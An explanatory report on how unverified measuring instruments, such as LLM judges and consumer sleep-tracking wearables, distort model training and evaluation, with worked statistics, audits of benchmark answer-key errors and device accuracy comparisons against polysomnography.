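# Training and evaluating models when the measuring instrument itself is unverified

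## What it means for a measuring instrument to be unverified

In supervised machine learning, developers train a model on labeled examples, then test it by comparing its outputs with the labels on examples it has not seen. These labels are often measurements made by a sensor, a human rater or another model, though textbooks mostly treat them as facts. If nobody knows how often the measurements are wrong, it is hard to tell what the model has learned, because the usual test relies on labels with the same problem.

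One example of a measuring instrument is a smartwatch that uses wrist movement and heart rate to divide the night into waking, light sleep, deep sleep and REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. Another is an LLM judge, a large language model that marks each of another model's answers to exam questions right or wrong.

In both cases, it is easy to confuse the target quantity, the instrument and the reading. The *target quantity* is what one wants to know, such as whether the person was asleep at ten past three or whether the answer is correct. The *instrument* is anything that turns a case into a value, including the watch, the judge and a human marker. The *reading* is the value it produces. The reading differs from the target whenever the instrument errs, yet a dataset usually stores the reading in a column headed "sleep" or "correct", and after a while people forget which of the two they have.

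The *reference standard* is the best available way to establish the target quantity. For sleep it is polysomnography, an overnight recording of brain waves, eye movements, muscle tone and breathing that a technician scores in 30-second epochs. For exam answers it may be an answer key, or a competent person who works through each answer. Reference standards are also imperfect. *From Biosignals to Bedside* (Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba, 2026), a review of machine learning on wearables, points out that polysomnography scorers do not fully agree with one another.

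### Where readings enter machine learning

A reading can be a training target, the value the model learns to reproduce. Oloko-Oba and colleagues trace the labels for wearable models to a few sources: a reference recording or a clinician's decision, a second device that stands in for the reference (a wrist motion tracker instead of polysomnography), or the wearer's account. With an LLM judge, the training target may be the judge's score, which the model being trained receives as a reward.

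A reading can also be a test label, the value against which people score the finished model. The two roles overlap. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) observe in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that a team which compares several versions of a system by a judge's scores and keeps the highest-scoring one is selecting by the judge, whether or not the team calls it that. The scores shape the product even though no one has trained on them.

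Since either set of labels may come from an instrument with known or unknown error rates, there are four combinations.

| | Test labels verified | Test labels unverified |
|---|---|---|
| **Training labels verified** | The score means roughly what it appears to mean. | The model may be good, but the score could be too high or too low. |
| **Training labels unverified** | Bad labels may have harmed the model, and the test can reveal it. | The score shows how well the model reproduces the instrument. |

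Unverified training labels are less of a problem when the test labels are reliable, because testing can reveal the errors the model has learned. This report is about the harder case, in which both the training and test labels are unverified. If a sleep model is trained on watch readings and scores 95% against further watch readings, the score shows only that the model can reproduce what the watch would record. How well it tracks sleep depends on the watch's errors, which nobody has measured.

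### Counting errors in a two-by-two table

Counting them requires running the instrument and the reference standard on the same cases. Suppose an LLM judge and an expert mark the same 100 answers. "Positive" here means a wrong answer, because the judge is used to catch wrong answers.

| | Expert: wrong | Expert: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: wrong** | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| **Judge: right** | 2 | 81 | 83 |
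| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of actual positives that the instrument calls positive, here 8 of 10, or 0.80. *Specificity* is the share of actual negatives that it calls negative, here 81 of 90, or 0.90. *Youden's J* is their sum minus one, here 0.70. It equals the rate of "wrong" marks on wrong answers (0.80) minus the rate on right answers (0.10), so it is 1 for a perfect instrument and 0 for one whose readings do not depend on the truth.

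The judge and the expert agree on 8 + 81 = 89 answers, but they would agree on some answers by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It equals (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if their marks were unrelated. The judge marks 17% of answers as wrong and the expert marks 10%, so p_e = 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 0.764. With p_o = 0.89, kappa = 0.126 / 0.236, or about 0.53.

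A judge that marks every answer right without reading it would agree with the expert on 90 answers, one more than the previous judge. Its sensitivity would be 0 and its specificity 1, so J and kappa would both be 0. This useless judge has higher raw agreement because nine in ten answers were right.

Sleep data are similarly lopsided, since people spend most of a night asleep. In Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), *Validity and clinical utility of a wrist-worn device against polysomnography*, a smartwatch matched polysomnography in 87% of epochs on average. Participants slept for about 82% of the recording, so a device that labeled every epoch as sleep would have scored about 82%.

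Abou Mrad and colleagues construct a pair of cases from clinical notes. Two judges each review 100 notes, five of them unsafe, and each agrees with clinicians on 95. One judge misses all five unsafe notes, while the other catches all five but raises five false alarms. Kappa is 0 for the first judge and about 0.64 for the second, even though their percent agreement is identical.

In real evaluations too, an LLM judge can agree closely with a human grader without showing that it can detect errors. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) used an LLM judge to grade data analyses written by other models, and one author graded a sample by hand. The judge and the author agreed on whether the explanation described the code faithfully in 102 of 105 responses. But the judge had marked every response faithful, including the three whose explanations the author found inaccurate,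 so the 97% agreement could not show whether it was able to detect such errors. Kappa was 0.000. Three misses are thin evidence that it can't, because a judge that catches six in ten such errors would still miss three in a row about one time in sixteen. On a separate set of 45 responses, chosen to be difficult, the same judge reached a kappa of 0.65 on the same question.

Kappa's own weakness is that it changes with the mix of cases. If the judge in the table keeps its sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90, kappa rises to 0.70 in a batch where half the answers are wrong and falls to 0.12 in a batch where one in a hundred is wrong. So a kappa from one batch does not describe the judge on another, and the four counts are more useful than any single figure computed from them. The names in the table also depend on whether the expert's marks count as a reference standard. If they are only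 a second opinion, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reporting positive and negative percent agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity.

### Unverified, inaccurate, imprecise, invalid

A measuring instrument is unverified when its error rates are unknown for the cases and the use at hand. It may still be excellent, because calling it unverified describes only what people know about it.

*Inaccurate* describes how often an instrument is wrong, not whether anyone has checked. A judge that misses two wrong answers in ten is inaccurate, but once someone has established that figure, the judge is verified and a statistician can allow for its errors. An unverified judge might miss none or nine, so the statistician doesn't know how much error to allow for.

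An instrument is *imprecise* when its repeated readings scatter. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's international vocabulary, *VIM3*, defines *measurement precision* (entry 2.15) as the closeness of repeated readings on the same or similar objects. Precision is a poor substitute for verification, though a tempting one because anyone can check it without a reference standard by measuring twice. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled small judge models several times on the same pairs of answers and found that their errors recurred almost every time. The smallest judge was consistent but picked the better answer less often than a coin toss would.

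An instrument is *invalid* when its readings track something other than the target quantity, such as the length of an answer instead of its correctness. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a valid judge: its verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and must change when a minimal edit alters it. Agreement with human labels does not guarantee either. In their tests, fixed models given only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections. An instrument that tracks length can therefore score fairly well in a two-by-two table if the long answers in the sample happen to be the correct ones. LLM output also reads well even when it is wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats this as a matter of face validity, which is whether an instrument appears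 to measure the right thing, and argues that much of the checking of LLM judges stops there.

*Longitudinal multi-night home-based sleep assessment before and after metabolic bariatric surgery* (Jerry, Bouwman and Nienhuijs, 2026) describes a study, now under way, whose main outcome comes from an unverified instrument. The researchers plan to follow 50 patients using a Garmin armband's nightly Sleep Score, which runs from 0 to 100. They state that no independent validation of this armband model exists, that results for earlier Garmin devices do not carry over, and that Garmin does not publish how it weights the score's components. The score may be good, but polysomnography alone could not confirm this, because a technician cannot read "sleep quality" on a 100-point scale off a recording. Someone would first have to define what the score is supposed to measure. Jerry and colleagues sensibly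 treat it as a non-diagnostic measure and interpret it alongside diaries and questionnaires.

### Verified for whom, in which version, for what

Metrologists distinguish verification from validation, but machine-learning papers tend to use the two words interchangeably. JCGM's *VIM3* defines *verification* (entry 2.44) as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements", which might be only the manufacturer's own specification. *Validation* (entry 2.45) adds that the requirements must be adequate for an intended use. The entry's example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. Verifying an instrument therefore does not establish that it is valid for a given use. The definition of "unverified" above includes this stricter requirement, because it specifies the cases and the use.

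An instrument can lose its verified status without changing when it is used on different people. Khayat and Floyd (2026), in *A smart watch crosses the threshold into clinical practice*, discuss a watch feature for detecting sleep apnea (repeated pauses in breathing) that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. A later study measured its specificity at 66.7%, against 87.7% in the agency's summary. That study had few participants without the disease, so the lower figure is uncertain. It also excluded people with significant heart or lung disease, who are common among patients referred for sleep testing. Khayat and Floyd consider the feature unproven in people with these conditions.

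The version of an instrument matters as much. *Wearables as Translational Physiomarkers and Clinical Endpoints in Insomnia Research* advises researchers to keep the same software version throughout a study, since any update may alter the algorithm and therefore the meaning of the data. For an LLM judge, the version includes the prompt. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial note-writing systems in which changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. An instrument's accuracy also depends on what it is used to measure. The watch that Guo and colleagues tested was passable at telling sleep from waking but not much better than chance at identifying REM sleep in the same people on the same nights.

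### Two hard cases

Validating a sleep-tracking watch on healthy adults does not establish how accurate it will be on patients with insomnia, partly because its accuracy depends on how much of the night the wearer sleeps. Suppose a watch correctly identifies 97% of sleeping epochs and 46% of waking ones. The same watch is right 92% of the time on someone who sleeps for 90% of the night, but only 82% of the time on someone who sleeps for 70%. A clinic can predict this drop if it knows the watch's sensitivity and specificity, but not if it knows only the overall accuracy.

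The prediction holds only if the two rates carry over. They may not, because people with insomnia may lie awake and still, which a motion sensor can record as sleep. Guo and colleagues measured 83% accuracy in insomnia patients and 90% in healthy participants. The watch also recognised a smaller share of the patients' waking epochs, but the margins were wide and overlapped, so data from the 98 participants cannot show how much of the accuracy gap comes from the watch and how much from longer waking. Under the definition used here, the watch is unverified for these patients until someone checks it on them, though the healthy-adult figures remain a reasonable first guess. In *Exploring the feasibility of modeling next-day fatigue and sleepiness*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) did check three sleep trackers against polysomnography in 28 patients before using tracker data to predict fatigue.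 Only three of those patients had Huntington's disease, too few to verify a tracker for that disease.

The second case is a judge that someone validated on last year's models and now applies to this year's answers, possibly to the same questions. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on mathematics answers from weaker, generally older models and tested them on answers from stronger, newer ones. Accuracy fell with every base model and training method they tried. Retraining on the newer answers always recovered some accuracy, up to 7.6 percentage points, so at least part of the loss came from the judge being out of date. Stronger models might also make subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any judge to catch. Switching to a newer judge may not help either, since Yang and colleagues found no reliable gain between successive releases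 in the commercial series they tested.

Zhang and Coston had checked their judge on models available in August 2026 and wanted to use it on five newer ones in September, so they graded a fresh sample by hand. The judge held up almost perfectly on whether the code did the right thing. Raw agreement on whether the response acknowledged a particular flaw in the data stayed near 90%, but kappa dropped from above 0.8 to 0.53, which they attributed to lopsided labels. The earlier validation therefore still held for the first question, but it was hard to tell whether it held for the second. Anthropic then released a new version of one of the five models, and Zhang and Coston graded 21 more responses.

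## Random and systematic label error, and what each does

An instrument that is wrong one time in ten may do almost no harm or a great deal of harm, depending on which cases it gets wrong. Here y is the target quantity, z is the reading, and x is the input the model sees, such as a night of wrist movement. The error is e = z − y. The examples in the table are about a watch that estimates how many minutes someone slept.

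| Kind of error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-zero noise | e averages 0 at every x and y | Some nights come out too long and others too short, with no pattern |
| Constant bias | e averages the same nonzero amount everywhere | The watch adds 20 minutes for every wearer |
| Input-dependent error | The average of e changes with x | The watch adds more minutes on nights with little movement |
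| Differential error | At the same y, e behaves differently across groups or outcomes | The watch adds more minutes for patients than for healthy people who slept equally long |
| Berkson error | y = z + u, where u averages 0 at every z | A dataset gives every patient on a ward the ward's average |

The same label error can be random for one model and systematic for another, depending on their inputs, although people usually call mean-zero noise random and biases systematic. Suppose an LLM judge adds a point to long answers and takes a point off short ones. For a model whose only input is the topic of each question, this error is random, provided length is unrelated to topic. If the model's input includes the answers, it can infer their length, so the error is systematic.

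Differential error can create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose patients and healthy people both sleep for 80% of the night, and a watch detects 97% of sleeping epochs in both groups. It detects 46% of waking epochs in the healthy group but only 30% in the patients, who lie still when awake. The watch then records 88% sleep for the healthy group and 92% for the patients, so the patients appear to sleep better.

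Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, is error in which the true values scatter around the reading, rather than the readings around the true value as with ordinary noise. Berkson error typically arises because many cases share one assigned value.

### Wrong readings in training, correct labels in the test

Suppose a developer fits a model by squared loss, which means choosing predictions that minimise the average of (z − prediction)². All cases with the same input x get the same prediction, c. Their average loss is

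E[(z − c)² | x] = Var(z | x) + (E[z | x] − c)²

where E[z | x] is the average reading at that input and Var(z | x) is the spread of the readings around it. The spread does not depend on c, so the best choice is c = E[z | x]. The model learns the average reading. Since z = y + e, that average equals

E[y | x] + E[e | x].

Training on many labels averages out noise whose mean is zero at every input, but the model still learns any error that the input predicts. If a watch's noise has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, averaging 900 similar nights reduces the noise in the average to about 30/√900, or one minute. If the watch also adds 20 minutes to everyone's sleep time, the model's predictions will be 20 minutes too long however many nights it trains on, which a test against polysomnography would reveal.

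Random label errors cancel out only if the model averages over them. A large network trained for long enough can memorise individual readings, including their errors, and then even purely random noise lowers its accuracy on a clean test. The loss function also matters, because a model fitted by absolute error learns the median reading, which skewed noise can shift even when the noise has a mean of zero.

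Berkson error in the training labels also harms the model. A model trained on ward averages cannot learn why one patient slept less than another on the same ward, because the labels don't contain those differences. The formula covers this case, since E[e | x] is not zero if the inputs predict how a patient differs from the ward's average.

### Noise in a predictor

Noise behaves differently when it is in an input, and more data does not remove it. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a fatigue score depends on true sleep time s, and the true relation is a straight line with slope β. The researcher has only the watch's reading w = s + u, where u is noise unrelated to s or to fatigue. The slope that least squares finds is the covariance of w and fatigue divided by the variance of w, which works out as

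fitted slope = β × Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(u)).

The fraction is the *reliability ratio*, the share of the variance in the readings that comes from variance in the truth. If people's true sleep has a standard deviation of 60 minutes and the watch's noise has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the ratio is 60² / (60² + 30²) = 3,600 / 4,500 = 0.8. If an hour of lost sleep adds one point of fatigue, it will appear to add 0.8 points. Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. The correlation between sleep and fatigue shrinks less, to about 89% of its true value, because it is multiplied by the square root of the ratio.

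Whether attenuation is a mistake depends on what the slope is used for. For predicting fatigue from the same watch's readings in similar people, 0.8 is the right slope, since part of any unusual reading is noise. It is the wrong slope for estimating how much an extra hour of sleep would help, or for predicting fatigue in anyone who switches to a more accurate watch. A model with several predictors can also attribute some of the lost effect to a correlated predictor. If people who sleep badly drink more coffee, a model with a noisy sleep reading will attribute some of the effect of poor sleep to coffee.

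A researcher studying how sleep affects fatigue might assign each patient the ward's average sleep time. If the relation is a straight line and patients' deviations from that average are unrelated to the other causes of fatigue, this Berkson error makes the estimate of the slope β less precise but does not bias it.

### When flipped classes move a classifier

With yes-or-no labels, an error flips the class. Take the LLM judge from the earlier table, which marks 80% of wrong answers as wrong and 10% of right answers as wrong. Let p be the probability that a given answer is wrong, judging by its features. The probability that the judge marks it wrong is

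q = 0.80p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.70p.

The 0.70 is Youden's J. A classifier that learns from many of the judge's labels estimates q and calls an answer wrong when q exceeds one half, which happens when p exceeds 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57. So it passes, for example, an answer that is 55% likely to be wrong, which a classifier trained on clean labels would reject.

If the instrument flips both classes at the same rate ρ, an input with probability p of being truly positive is labeled positive with probability q = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p. As long as ρ is below one half, q exceeds one half exactly when p does, so the noise doesn't shift the threshold or change the best classifier, although learning it takes more data. This holds even if ρ varies from input to input, provided it stays below one half. The variation may still make a simple model less accurate, because reducing its errors in one region can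 increase them in another, and errors in the noisier regions count for less during training.

Asymmetric noise can be much worse than the judge example suggests. The watch in the earlier section correctly labels 97% of sleeping epochs and 46% of waking ones, so it labels the other 54% of waking epochs as sleep. If p is now the probability of sleep, the watch labels an epoch as sleep with probability q = 0.54 + 0.43p. Because q is above one half even when the person is certainly awake, a classifier trained on this watch's labels with the usual cutoff would label every epoch as sleep. But q still rises with p, so a developer who knew the watch's two error rates could recover the right decisions by raising the cutoff to 0.755. The developer would need a verified sample to find those rates.

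This calculation assumes that, for a given true state (asleep or awake), the watch's mistakes don't depend on the input. A real motion sensor probably detects restless waking better than motionless waking, so a model trained on its labels could learn to detect the first and call the second sleep, much as the watch does.

### A fixed model and a faulty answer key

Now suppose the model is finished and the errors are in the test labels. The model is right on a share a of the cases, the answer key is right on a share r, and they make their mistakes independently. With only two possible labels, the model matches the key when both are right or both are wrong:

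measured accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − r).

If the key is 90% accurate, a model with a true accuracy of 0.95 scores 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A model with a true accuracy of 0.80 scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and a perfect model scores 0.90. The better model still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 15 points to 12 because the formula multiplies every gap by 2r − 1. The smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, a tester needs about 2.4 times as many questions to separate these two models with the same confidence.

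A faulty key also distorts the list of a model's apparent mistakes, and more so for better models. The 0.95 model appears to fail 14% of the questions, but in about two thirds of those cases the model is right and the key is wrong. For the 0.80 model, the share is under a third. So an auditor who checks only a very strong model's failures should expect to find mostly errors in the key, even when the key is fairly good.

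With open-ended answers, two wrong answers rarely match, so the second term is close to zero and measured accuracy is close to a·r. Even a perfect model scores only r. A score clearly above r means the model and the key share errors, which is likely when the training labels came from the same source as the key. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (Vasquez, 2026) reports a score that fell from about 0.54 against routine catalogue labels to about 0.03 against independent ones (discussed in a later section).

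If the test labels for a numerical prediction task contain independent, mean-zero noise, every model's average squared error rises by the variance of the noise, so the models' ranking stays the same. A constant bias in the labels can reverse the ranking, because it favours a model that has the same bias.

### How many answer keys are wrong

The standard early count of label errors is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and paid crowd workers to check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in each set were wrong, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

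Audits of harder tests have since found far higher error rates. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented its 2,500 expert-written questions as having unambiguous and easily verifiable solutions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

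The makers' selection method probably made this worse. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, a question reached human review only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. A question with a wrong key tends to pass such a filter, because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. If 3% of 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and all of them passed, they would have made up 16% of the questions reviewers saw.

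*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was a broader audit. According to *ATLAS* (2026), it kept 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The revisions dealt with faulty problem statements as well as faulty answers, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answer keys. Seven models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose statement or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up roughly a sixth to a third of the test, which is close to FutureHouse's figure.

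Even the verified questions contained errors. *The Missing Primitive* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, had experts review 200 problems from the parts of HLE-Verified that the dataset's makers had approved or revised. The experts dropped 18 as unsuitable and found wrong official answers in 15 of the remaining 182, about 8%. Correcting those answers changed 11 of the strongest model's results from wrong to right and none the other way.

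The highest error rate found in any part of HLE is in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions in their own subfields, covering the 98 of 202 HLE physics questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The question or the reference answer was defective in 86 of them, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 4, and the model had made a real mistake in only 8. Nobody reviewed the other 104 questions, so at least 86 of the 202 (about 43%) were defective.

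HLE's makers removed the errors that a public bug bounty had confirmed by March 2025. In September 2026 they released HLE-Rolling, an updated version that Scale Labs describes as a way forward once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the r in the formula above. They also made HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that scores on HLE-Diamond are not directly comparable with scores on the old set, and gives no error rate for it. That rate may not be zero, given the 8% that survived in HLE-Verified.

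Like HLE, FrontierMath contained many errors, even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its very difficult problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

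### What corrections do to scores and rankings

The HLE physics results fit the formula for open-ended answers well. With 116 of 202 questions left after the audit, r is about 0.57, so gaps between models on the original set should be a little over half their true size. Among the six models Ansari and colleagues tested, the gap between the strongest, GPT-5.6-Sol, and the weakest, Qwen3.8-27B, was 23 points before the audit and 40 after it. The correction broke one tie but did not otherwise change the ranking.

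However, part of that fit comes from how the audit selected questions. It removed questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, which raises the score even if the answer keys were correct. If the model had earned nothing on the 86 removed questions, dropping them alone would have raised its score from 47% to 82%, and its corrected score was 79%. The higher score therefore adds little evidence beyond the physicists' judgment that the keys were wrong. The condensed-matter physics test gives a cleaner comparison because the auditors reviewed every question, repaired 29 of the 50 and dropped only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on that test rose from 61% to 87% with the same grader.

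The table gives three models' average accuracy over four attempts, in percent, before and after correction, on four of the study's six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter) | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| UGPhysics (undergraduate) | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
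| PHYBench (up to Olympiad level) | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |

When the PHYBench scores were corrected, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last to first and Gemini lost a 20-point lead, although the corrected scores are so close that none of the three models is clearly best. Of the 56 failures that the physicists examined, 40 came from the grader, a program that compares formulas by their form, and 13 came from defective questions or answers. For example, the grader gave no credit for a tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. Such a grader penalises models for their notation, so its error rate can differ from one model to the next. With this differential error, the formula no longer guarantees that the better model stays ahead.

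The audit may have introduced a milder version of the same problem. On four benchmarks, including UGPhysics and PHYBench, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. A defective question stayed in if GPT-5.6-Sol matched its key, even if the other models had answered it properly. This favours GPT-5.6-Sol in the corrected scores, where it came first on all six benchmarks. The bias cannot explain its lead on the condensed-matter test, where selection did not depend on any model's answers. On that test, correction moved Kimi K3, an open model, from a half-point lead to third place, about three points behind.

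Removing medical exam questions with disputed keys hardly changed how the models ranked in one study. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the keys of 612 questions without seeing any model's answer, which kept it from simply siding with the models. The sample was mostly questions on which the leading models disagreed or which all twelve models in the study had missed. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, upheld 125 of the 136 objections. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points, and the only change in ranking was between two models that had been tied. No human checked the objections, so the audit is itself unverified.

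Other tests suggest that model rankings are not always so stable. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) measured how scores on five benchmarks changed when flagged tasks were left out. The average gain was about 13 points on DABstep and several points on software engineering tests, which the paper considers enough to matter for decisions based on rankings. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports that removing questions flagged by BenchMarker, a tool that looks for badly written questions, changed model rankings more than removing the same number at random. The flagged questions may also have differed from the rest in topic or difficulty, so bad writing is not the only possible explanation.

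Repairing the questions would avoid that problem, but repairs can leave old flaws in place and add new ones. Three language models used BenchMarker's feedback to rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but BenchMarker found new flaws in more than half of the rewritten questions.

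## How accurate consumer wearables are

In most comparisons with polysomnography, watches and rings detected over 90% of sleeping epochs but only a quarter to a half of waking ones, and they often misclassified sleep stages. Both the sensors and the software that interprets their data contribute to these errors.

### From light sensor to sleep stage

Most of the measurements from a watch or ring come from two sensors. One shines a light, often green, into the skin and measures how much comes back, a technique called photoplethysmography. Blood absorbs light, so the reflection dims slightly with each heartbeat. Software times the gaps between these pulses to calculate heart rate and heart rate variability, a measure of how uneven the gaps are. The other sensor, an accelerometer, records movement in three directions.

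Movement easily spoils the light signal. Oloko-Oba and colleagues explain that it causes fluctuations at the same frequencies as the pulse, so a simple filter often cannot remove them. For example, an arm that swings 1.5 times a second can look like a heart beating 90 times a minute. This is less of a problem at night, when people mostly keep still.

Two brands of wearable may not measure the same thing. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (Jamieson, Chico and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whoop bands measure resting heart rate every second and Withings watches every ten minutes. Apple and Fitbit use different formulas for heart rate variability, so their figures are not interchangeable.

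A watch cannot record the brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone that technicians score, so it infers the sleep stage from other changes in the body that accompany sleep. According to *Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety* (Düking, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2026), the main ones are that heart rate falls and becomes more variable as a person falls asleep, and that movement declines further in deep sleep and stops in REM sleep for most people. The device sends its readings through a phone to the company's servers, where a proprietary algorithm that outsiders usually cannot inspect assigns a stage to each part of the night. *Evaluating Accuracy in Five Commercial Sleep-Tracking Devices* (2024) notes that such algorithms fall short of the reporting standards that would let others reproduce them.

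Verily, a health technology company, has described more openly how its watch uses a trained model to measure sleep. Saeb, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of the Verily Study Watch for measuring sleep compared to polysomnography*, explain that software first converts the light signal into a pulse rate. A neural network then uses the pulse rate across the night to estimate, every 30 seconds, the probabilities of waking, light sleep, deep sleep and REM sleep. Verily trained the network on 10,000 nights that human scorers had labeled from polysomnography, the reference standard. It later added accelerometer data and tuned the network on 30 more nights from a laboratory in California.

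In *How Far Can Wearable-Compatible Signals Go?*, Wang (2026) tried to estimate how much information is lost without brain waves. Wang trained the same small network on three datasets to recognise five sleep stages. It reached a kappa of 0.26 with heart rate and movement from an Apple Watch, 0.49 with laboratory recordings of heart rhythm, breathing and blood oxygen, and 0.80 with brain waves and eye movements. Wang attributes the gap between 0.49 and 0.80 to the missing brain signals. However, each dataset came from different people, and the brain-wave set had only 20 healthy sleepers, so some of the gap may reflect easier recordings. Devices that don't record brain waves can also score above 0.49. The Verily watch reached 0.64, although it had far more training data, healthy wearers and only four states to distinguish.

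### Why lying still counts as sleep

Someone lying awake in the dark barely moves and has a slow pulse, much like someone asleep. An algorithm optimized for overall accuracy will usually label such an epoch as sleep, because most still epochs are sleep.

Suppose a woman spends 480 minutes in bed, asleep for 420 and awake for 60. She lies still throughout her sleep and for 40 of the waking minutes, so her watch records 460 still minutes, of which 420 (91%) are sleep. If its sensors cannot distinguish the still waking minutes from sleep, the most accurate rule is to label every still minute as sleep. That rule labels 440 of the 480 minutes (92%) correctly but detects only 20 of the 60 waking minutes.

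Real devices also use the pulse, which helps somewhat. Still, Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, found that the devices labeled between 40% and 54% of waking epochs as light sleep. The researchers suggest that the devices default to light sleep when the signals are ambiguous, because it is the most common stage and its heart rate and movement lie between the extremes.

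An algorithm could instead leave doubtful epochs blank. When Wang dropped the 20% of epochs the network was least confident about, kappa on the laboratory recordings rose from 0.45 to 0.51. Dropping half the epochs raised it to 0.62. A developer could use this to get cleaner training labels, but the blanks would fall disproportionately on ambiguous moments, such as the transition from waking to sleep, so a model trained on the remaining epochs would rarely encounter them.

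### Two large comparisons

*Accuracy of 11 Wearable, Nearable, and Airable Consumer Sleep Trackers* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2023) tested the devices on 75 adults at a hospital and a sleep clinic in South Korea. Five were watches or rings, three sat beside or under the sleeper, and three were phone apps. All the participants complained of poor sleep, and about half already had a polysomnography appointment for a suspected disorder. Schyvens and colleagues tested six wrist devices on 62 adults in Antwerp, some healthy and some with suspected sleep apnea, each for one night.

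The table shows results for the wearables and for the best tracker of each other kind. Sensitivity is the percentage of sleeping epochs classified correctly, and specificity is the same percentage for waking epochs. Kappa measures agreement on four states (three for the Withings watch, which merges deep and REM sleep).

| Device | Study | People | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
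| Google Pixel Watch | Lee | 30 | 98 | 23 | 0.40 |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch 5 | Lee | 22 | 91 | 48 | 0.42 |
| Fitbit Sense 2 | Lee | 26 | 96 | 27 | 0.42 |
| Apple Watch 8 | Lee | 26 | 96 | 45 | 0.30 |
| Oura Ring 3 | Lee | 53 | 93 | 38 | 0.35 |
| Amazon Halo Rise (bedside radar) | Lee | 28 | 89 | 66 | 0.48 |
| SleepRoutine (phone app) | Lee | 67 | 93 | 72 | 0.56 |
| Apple Watch 8 | Schyvens | 20 | 96 | 52 | 0.53 |
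| Fitbit Sense | Schyvens | 37 | 93 | 49 | 0.42 |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | Schyvens | 39 | 92 | 48 | 0.41 |
| Whoop 4.0 | Schyvens | 40 | 94 | 40 | 0.37 |
| Withings Scanwatch | Schyvens | 41 | 94 | 31 | 0.22 |
| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | Schyvens | 25 | 96 | 29 | 0.21 |

The devices differ far more in specificity than in sensitivity. Kappa can be the same even when specificity differs widely. The Galaxy Watch and the Fitbit Sense 2 both scored 0.42, although the Galaxy detected nearly twice as much of the waking time.

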